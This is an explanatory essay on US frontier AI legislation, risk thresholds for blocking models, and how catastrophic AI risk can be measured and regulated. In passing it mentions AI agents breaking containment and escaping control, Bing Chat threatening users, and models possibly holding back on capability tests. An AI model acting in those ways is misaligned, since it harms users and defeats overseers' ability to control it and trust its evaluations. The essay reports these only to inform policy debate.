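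In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave some congressional offices its own draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft uses the California figures for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale. The FRONTIER Act also makes catastrophic risk the condition for an emergency order, so the two texts differ less in their figures than in the causes they list and in who decides.

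| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Causes | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, with review afterwards | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
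| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register with the department and certify themselves |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also points out that the three causes leave out AI-powered fraud. The first objection has force because a threshold ignores how likely the deaths are. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of killing 40 people and another has a 5% chance of killing 100. The expected number of deaths is 36 for the first model and five for the second, yet the government could seek to stop only the second.

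A much lower threshold, such as a single death, would let an official threaten to suspend almost any popular model, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably play some part in a few deaths every year, as cars and medicines do. A government could avoid this problem by matching its powers to the severity of the risk. For example, it could require developers to fix moderate risks and reserve suspension for severe ones.

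Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted on thezvi, the blog of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, and that the government would keep its other tools. But he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

His point about California is accurate but not decisive, because one text uses the figure to define a planning duty and the other uses it as a condition for stopping a model. A high figure does limited damage in a planning duty, since a developer that looks for ways its model could kill 50 people will also learn a good deal about how it could kill ten. But if the government can stop a model only over a risk of at least 50 deaths, it cannot stop one over a risk of ten, however well it understands that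 risk.

Mowshowitz argues that the break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is, since an incident on that scale plainly deserved a report but would trigger nothing. He is probably right that it would not lead to a model being blocked. His point about reporting is weaker, because the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, whatever the damage. Cimino says Anthropic's draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems.

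The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control. OpenAI could still shut its agents down once it discovered the attack, so a developer in the same position might argue that it had never lost control. Cimino's description of the trigger in Anthropic's draft fits the OpenAI case better.

### Who decides, and how soon

Other critics object more to the procedure than to the figures. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, notes that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Lowering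 the threshold to ten deaths would not address either complaint. Together, the threshold and the procedure would let the government act only on dangers that are close to catastrophic and that it can prove in court.

Cimino replied that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over workplace or chemical hazards, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. CNA reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Mowshowitz answers Cimino that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model before arguing about it.

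The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what Mowshowitz wants. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent to allow it. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A mistaken order could keep a safe model off the market for several weeks, whereas under Anthropic's draft a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge considers the case.

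The FRONTIER Act's use of "imminent" is also less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which describes the risk rather than the disaster itself. If a model already gives effective help with a biological weapon, the Secretary could argue that the risk exists today even if an attacker would need another year in the laboratory. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

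Both texts would also take powers away from other parts of government. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency procedure, though the Act would not prevent them from acting on other grounds. According to CNA, Anthropic's draft forbids any other federal agency or officer to suspend a model, though Cimino says it does not affect national security powers or export controls. If he is right, Mother Jones overstates the limits when it says the government could not regulate a model that threatened smaller harm, but the government would still lack an emergency power designed for such a model.

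The definition has the opposite effect when it limits the states. The FRONTIER Act bars them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose or audit catastrophic risks, so raising the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic leaves the states more power. On its face, the bill would let a state require developers to publish their tests for everyday fraud. The bar on state incident-reporting requirements is wider, because it covers safety and security incidents regardless of how much harm they cause. Hashim says Anthropic's draft treats state laws much as the FRONTIER Act does, but would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to revise that part of the draft after the criticism.

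Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that Anthropic's proposal was "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Neither is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

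## Whether catastrophic risk can be measured well enough for a standard

If the government can stop a model over a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, someone has to estimate that risk. Some in industry object that nobody knows how. A standard for screw threads works because two inspectors with the same gauge get the same reading, and its committee recorded a method engineers already trusted. No method for estimating rare, severe harms from AI has a similar record, so a standard written now could lead auditors to certify guesses.

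### Two industry responses to immature methods

SIIA (2024) raised this objection in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse. The trade group described efforts to understand and reduce misuse risk as "in their infancy" and said that technical guidance and formal standards for the draft's objectives did not yet exist. It therefore asked NIST to label some practices "aspirational" and to indicate when technical guidance on them might follow.

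SIIA worried that a voluntary practice nobody knew how to carry out could become a legal duty, because Colorado had already written NIST guidance into law. For example, the draft advised developers to widen access to a model only if they had adequately managed the risk of misuse. Each developer would set its own risk tolerance, but SIIA expected others to demand zero possibility of harm. Labeling a practice "aspirational" would give a court less reason to treat failure to carry it out as negligence, but it would also give developers an excuse to skip the practice until NIST removed the label.

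The Frontier Model Forum (2024), the large developers' safety body, filed its comments the same day. It agreed about the state of the science, calling the metrology (the study of measurement) "still relatively immature". But it welcomed the draft, asked for more detail in several places and said best practices should change as knowledge improves.

A year later, when NIST was drafting a standard on how to test AI systems, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked it to include separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and to feed the result into international standards. The Forum compared these models with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which takes one kind of picture and gives one kind of answer, so testers know roughly what can go wrong. A general-purpose model accepts almost any request, which makes its abilities and risks much harder to specify in advance. The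 Forum saw this difficulty as a reason to write dedicated guidance, though SIIA might see it as a reason to promise less.

SIIA asked NIST to prioritise measurement science for misuse risk and to collect the key research in one place. SIIA, the Forum and the safety researchers who commented therefore agree that NIST should help develop better methods, but they disagree about how firmly it should recommend a practice before the method for it is ready.

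### The argument that requirements improve measurement

Critics of the objection reply that measurement improves when somebody has to do it, so an unmeasured risk is a reason to write measurement standards. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this argument, observing that harms in insurance, finance and public health became countable "only through institutional design". Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that researchers use to count injuries from drugs. Doctors can now identify liver damage with a laboratory test and record it, and researchers can add up the cases.

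This history suggests that institutions can make a risk measurable, but it does not show that a legal requirement is the best way to do so. Carpenter and colleagues take no position on how governments should regulate AI. The process also took a century, which is a discouraging precedent for a technology that changes every few months.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) concede that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They still want companies and regulators to start making estimates and learn from experience how far to rely on them. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, usually without stating it. Society will find it hard to agree on an acceptable level, and Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the discussion early.

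The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies extreme risks from AI, made a more concrete proposal to NIST. Its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that developers keep a track record of their predictions about models' capabilities. If a developer forecasts that its next model will score 40% on a hacking test and the model scores 70%, the developer and anyone else who can read the record learn that its forecasts are too low. MIRI also asked for quantitative risk thresholds that third parties review, but it warned that evaluations may create a false sense of security.

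A requirement can also make measurement worse, because a company has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would block a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also divide a risk into steps and have a different person estimate each, which would make it harder for any one person to manipulate the total. The argument for requirements is much stronger when someone independent checks the results.

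### From a test score to a safeguard

In a capability evaluation, testers choose a dangerous task, give the model the tools an attacker would have, and score its attempts. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says testers should work as hard as a likely attacker to get the best performance out of the model. It also recommends that developers repeat the tests during training and after release, because better prompts and software tools can make a finished model more capable.

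A score is not yet a risk. Koessler and colleagues consider a limit on risk more principled than a capability threshold, but harder to check. They therefore propose using a risk limit to decide where to set a capability threshold:

1. A regulator or company sets a limit on risk. For example, a model must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.
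2. Analysts map how a model could contribute to that damage.
3. They estimate which abilities would push the risk over the limit unless the developer added safeguards.
4. Those abilities become the capability threshold, and testers check each new model for them.

Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the threshold but not determine it. They think a company should also consider expert judgement and engineering principles, such as having more than one layer of protection.

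*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) shows what the mapping in step 2 can look like. It maps six risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control, from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is a model that can help someone make a chemical or biological agent, the event is the agent's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The maps do not include probabilities, but they help a developer see where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence. They also partly answer Cohere's complaint that research on catastrophic risk lacks clear threat models.

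Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, pair each key risk indicator, which measures danger, with a key control indicator, which measures protection. A risk indicator might be a model's score on a hacking test. A control indicator might be how well the developer protects the weights from theft, or how often users get past the safeguards. In their fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the order of $500 million below 1%. If the developer cannot reach that level, it must pause development until it can.

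Any two of the score, the protection and the tolerated risk determine the third. A developer that cannot improve its security and will not accept more risk has to limit the model's capabilities.

The difficulty is in linking capabilities to risks quantitatively, which Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote "remains challenging". They suggest asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. A score on that task would then indicate real-world risk, but only on the basis of the experts' opinions.

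Frontier developers already use a looser version of this pairing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers' policies typically have one threshold for dangerous abilities and another for whether the safeguards make training or release acceptable. The second usually depends on a judgement, such as OpenAI's assessment of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A standard could therefore adopt the existing structure, and most of the new work would be tying the judgement to a stated level of risk.

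### How capability tests fail

Tests can become too easy for newer models, as happened with the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks and the newest models. Campos and colleagues argue that when a model is clearly capable of causing harm, further capability tests cannot show that it is safe, so the developer needs positive evidence that it will not cause the harm. In early 2025, they knew of no method that could provide strong guarantees of this for large language models.

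A low score is also ambiguous, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may have held back. Carpenter and colleagues point out that tests also depend on which dangers the testers have thought of. A high score is less ambiguous, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can. But even a real ability may not lead to harm, as the gap between the written and laboratory studies in biology suggests.

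These failures matter most if a standard lets a developer drop safeguards after a low score, and less if it requires extra safeguards after a high one. A misleading high score usually leads, at worst, to unnecessary precautions. These have drawbacks, such as blocking a legitimate scientist's questions, but the developer can remove them if later evidence shows they aren't needed.

### A risk chain with numbers

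Suppose analysts want to estimate how often criminals using an AI model would cause a catastrophe by attacking an electricity grid. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Who could narrow the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 2 | 6 | 18 | Police and intelligence agencies |
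| Attackers get past the model's safeguards | 10% | 30% | 90% | The developer's red team |
| They break into the grid's control systems | 2% | 10% | 50% | Capability testers |
| They cause a blackout before operators stop them | 5% | 10% | 20% | Grid operators |
| The blackout becomes a catastrophe | 1% | 5% | 25% | Engineers and emergency planners |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.000002 | 0.0009 | 0.405 | |

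The middle column gives one catastrophe about every 1,100 years, the low column one every 500,000 years, and the high column one every two and a half years. The range at each step spans at most a factor of 25, but the final range spans a factor of about 200,000.

That range is too pessimistic about the analysts, because it assumes that they err in the same direction at every step. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out. Each middle value differs from its low and high values by a factor of 3, 3, 5, 2 or 5. If each range is a 90% interval and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is:

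exp √[(ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 5)²] ≈ 17

The analysts could then say with 90% confidence that the rate is between one catastrophe every 19,000 years and one every 65 years. If the same optimistic person supplied all five estimates, the errors would probably not be independent, and the true uncertainty would be wider.

If testers use a realistic copy of the grid's network and establish that the chance of breaking in is exactly 10%, the factor falls from 17 to about 10. If a red team also measures the safeguards perfectly, the factor falls to about 8. Even flawless work by the developer would leave most of the uncertainty, because the developer does not know how many attackers there are or how well the grid would cope. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers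 and society's weak points.

Developers can measure changes in risk much better than its absolute level. If a new model raises the chance that an attempt to break into a power grid succeeds from 10% to 20%, and nothing else changes, the risk doubles whether there are two attempts a year or 18, so a developer can report that ratio without knowing anything about the attackers. The calculation fails if the better model also attracts more attackers, or if the grid's operators use it to strengthen their defences. Still, being able to measure relative changes is a good reason to base safeguards on capability thresholds while estimates of the total risk remain poor.

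### How nuclear and aviation regulators treat rare accidents

The Federal Aviation Administration's 1988 guidance says failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for 114,155 years to reach a billion hours, which is longer than any manufacturer can run a test.

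Engineers instead calculate the rate from smaller failures they can observe. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows the possible consequences. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of three hydraulic systems, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. But if a single event, such as an engine breaking apart, disables all three once in a million hours, the real risk is about 1,000 times the calculated risk.

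Regulators then compare the estimate with a limit. In Britain's nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 for each plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals to help decide which general requirements all plants should meet. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, in which a risk limit would help set the capability thresholds.

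The maximum probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year across industries and countries, according to Koessler et al. Better measurement cannot settle which limit is right, because that depends on how much risk a society will accept for a benefit. Koessler et al. and Campos et al. both say that regulators, not companies, should ultimately decide.

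AI differs from nuclear power and aviation in ways that limit the comparison, some of which the Frontier Model Forum describes in its report on thresholds. Nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates for components, while AI developers rely mainly on qualitative judgements and expert estimates. Aviation rules deal mostly with accidents, whereas much of the risk from AI comes from people who intend harm and can change their methods when a safeguard blocks them. AI developers can also break a rare event into parts to analyse it, but they cannot yet expect the same precision.

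### Asking insurers about attacks that never happened

Terrorism is a closer comparison, because terrorists also adapt. Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. Carpenter and colleagues quote one request, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the quantity of caesium and the wind direction, and insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation claims.

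Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for AI:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines these estimates with earlier ones and publishes the result.
4. The agency writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

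The Atlanta request was mainly about losses, so also asking underwriters for probabilities makes the task much harder. But an analyst who counts only past events gives every new kind of disaster an expected loss of zero, even though a $50 billion disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance each year has an expected loss of $50 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can judge a frightening story sceptically and, if appropriate, give it a very low probability. But the underwriters may themselves be too anxious. In the researchers' mathematical model, one exaggerated estimate is more likely to trigger a false alarm in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

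The researchers have not shown that the process works for AI, and they say the best way to find out is to try it. Underwriters can check their estimates of hurricane losses against later claims, but they have no claims from AI catastrophes. The process would produce explicit figures that others could challenge, though nobody would know at first how accurate those figures were.

### The estimates of 272 experts

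For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked AI experts directly for probabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

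For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They considered one future in which governments and organisations add no new AI safeguards, and another in which they take practical, cost-effective measures.

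Without new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risk categories more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With practical measures, five categories stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows four of the five categories the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
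| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The 21% estimate counts either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so it is not the chance of a million deaths alone. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The categories also overlap. Help with a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the percentages together could count the same risk twice.

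The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty because they show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

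The mix of participants may have raised the estimates. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and each person rated only risks within their own expertise. Discussion between rounds can correct misunderstandings but not a mistaken assumption that nearly everyone shares. Agreement among 200 people who have read the same research is therefore much weaker evidence than 200 independent measurements.

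Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, in one case 800 million deaths, so their lower estimates do not show that the experts were wrong. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

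They also argue that a 10% chance over five years, or about 2% a year, would be intolerable under many systems for managing risk. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, it would be 20 times the level that Britain considers unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. The comparison is weakened because the experts' published percentages combine deaths with financial and political harm. A standards body would learn more from a survey that asked about each kind of harm separately.

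For now, the results are more useful for deciding which risks to study first than for setting a limit that a model must meet. They also give researchers predictions to check later. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that none of them led to a catastrophe by September 2030 would be at most 15%, so five years without one would count against the experts' estimates. But the risks are probably correlated, which would make five years without a catastrophe more likely and therefore weaker evidence against the estimates.

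## How much evidence should be required before a standard is set

Two officials who agree that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% can still disagree about whether to write a standard. One may think 1% easily justifies some precautions, while the other wants proof that the danger is real before companies have to pay for anything. They disagree in particular about who should have to prove what.

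American law places the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A furniture maker can sell a new chair without prior approval, and the government must show that the chair is dangerous before banning it. Inconclusive evidence therefore keeps a drug off the market but doesn't stop the sale of a chair. Evidence about catastrophic risks from AI is often inconclusive, so who bears the burden of proof can decide whether a standard is set.

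A regulator can err by acting against a danger that isn't real, which wastes money and may deprive people of useful products, or by ignoring a danger that is real. Demanding more proof before setting a standard makes the first error rarer but the second more common, and demanding less does the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

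### The fight over SB 1047

California's legislature faced this choice in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the electricity grid, and take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the bill would also have banned the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Like the rule for drugs, the ban would have required some assurance of safety before release.

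Many opponents said the danger was imaginary. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said in its *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that legislators were relying on "science fiction fantasies". In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with demonstrable risks such as discrimination and misinformation.

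Meta vice president Rob Sherman made a different objection, that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). He also argued that developers would become liable for events they could not prevent, which would discourage them from releasing open models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a newsletter on California politics. Someone who takes biological weapons seriously could accept both points.

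Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener that the bill would impose "unproven and arbitrary burdens" and bring California benefits that were "essentially nil". It pointed out that creating biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. Those laws punish attackers but do not require developers to check whether their models could help with an attack. The firm made a stronger point when it said that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to apply. It also objected to making executives certify risks under penalty of perjury. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative.

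Wiener removed the perjury penalty and a proposed new state agency from the bill in August, after advice from industry, according to Bustamante. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill and that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

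In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the bill was about tangible dangers and had nothing to do with *The Terminator*. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and that the largest developers had already promised to test for such threats. He also argued that legislators who wait until standards are completely clear will never pass a law.

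Lofgren and Wiener used different kinds of evidence. She was right that nobody had shown that a model had caused mass casualties. Wiener cited what models might soon be able to do and called the evidence substantial, although the early studies by RAND and OpenAI had found that models gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack. His argument about waiting is stronger because it doesn't depend on those studies.

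### The veto and the expert report

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in late August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

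Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he did not ask for proof of past harm. He wanted rules informed by an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Such an analysis is a forecast, so his standard of evidence was broader than Cohere's. Wiener answered in a statement published by the California State Senate that the bill did rest on empirical evidence, and that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

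The governor then asked three academics to advise him: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill but rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. It would also accept computer models and simulations, comparisons with past cases, and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail.

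Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a nuclear weapon, which nobody needs to see explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The example shows that prediction can be evidence, but it makes predictions about AI seem better supported than they are. Physicists could calculate the energy of a bomb from a well-tested theory, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

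The historical cases are more useful because they show the harm that delay can cause. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had known for years about weaknesses like the ones it exploited, but policymakers had responded to individual incidents without fixing the underlying design. As more businesses and homes connected, the design became much harder to change.

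Bommasani and colleagues also argued that the evidence had grown since the veto. For instance, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test. But they still classed AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as risks with growing but unclear evidence, and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk. For the time being, they mainly recommended ways to collect more evidence, including published safety information, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. SB 53 later required several of these measures and, unlike SB 1047, did not ban the release of a model.

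### How a demand for evidence can prevent its collection

The companies a standard would cover hold some of the most relevant evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) concludes that a high standard of proof can defeat its own purpose. A government may wait indefinitely if it won't require disclosure until it has evidence of danger, and that evidence is in records nobody has to disclose.

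Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as saying in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". If that applies to every new rule, governments could not require reports on marginal risk until someone understood that risk without them.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons to think the available evidence understates some dangers. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, such as openly offensive statements, more than subtle bias or effects on society. And a good record can mislead engineers about rare failures, as nine successful launches did before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986.

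Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns employees against putting product dangers in writing, because an injured person's lawyer could use the document in court. A company that follows this advice will have few records to disclose. If the law requires every developer to write a risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage.

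### The tobacco comparison

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They print three quotations with the topic removed and ask the reader to guess which one is about AI. One is from a doctor speaking to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one is from Lofgren and other members of Congress writing about SB 1047.

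Bommasani and colleagues describe the tobacco case in more detail. By the mid-1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one had found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies privately confirmed the danger while publicly emphasising doubt. The first compulsory warning on cigarette packets came in 1966 and said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

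The resemblance between the quotations proves little. Someone hiding a real danger and someone rightly doubting a false one will ask for evidence in the same words. The cases are also selected, since tobacco and climate change are famous because the warnings were correct. A fair sample would include false alarms, such as the US government's attempts in the 1990s to restrict encryption software for fear that it would shield criminals. Courts and officials later lifted those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

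Tobacco also differs from catastrophic AI risk because smokers were already dying, so even a rule limited to observed harm would have allowed regulation in the 1950s. The history is a good argument for making companies disclose their internal research, but a weak one for acting before any harm occurs. Damage to the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues mention more briefly, is a closer parallel because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and the prediction led others to look for it.

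### Two kinds of regulation

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it strengthens the case for process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making developers keep and share records.

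They propose 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and incident reporting. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, they found that the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures. At the national level, the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

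Critics object that these duties are burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that the large developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Critics also fear that the records will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence is supposed to affect policy.

One of the 15 measures blurs their distinction. It would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals. A company that documented weaker safeguards than everyone else could lose a lawsuit, so the measure would push companies to strengthen their safeguards as well as document them. Casper and colleagues welcome this pressure, but a trade group could reasonably call the measure a substantive rule.

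The proposal nevertheless comes close to the position they criticise. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, Li and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, called for evidence-based AI policy. According to Casper and colleagues, the seventeen wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for a lower standard for record-keeping. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites a further article, published in *Science* in 2025, by all seventeen and Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer of the California group.

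Casper and colleagues' better criticism is that the seventeen set vague milestones, such as completing research on the marginal risk of each danger. Researchers can always study a risk further, so without a deadline or a definition of "enough", an opponent of regulation could say at any time that a milestone remained unmet.

### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor are even more sceptical of forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they call a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because better measurements could settle whether the asteroid would hit, and later did. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because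 more observations won't reveal whether a war will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system pursuing the wrong goals to be speculative.

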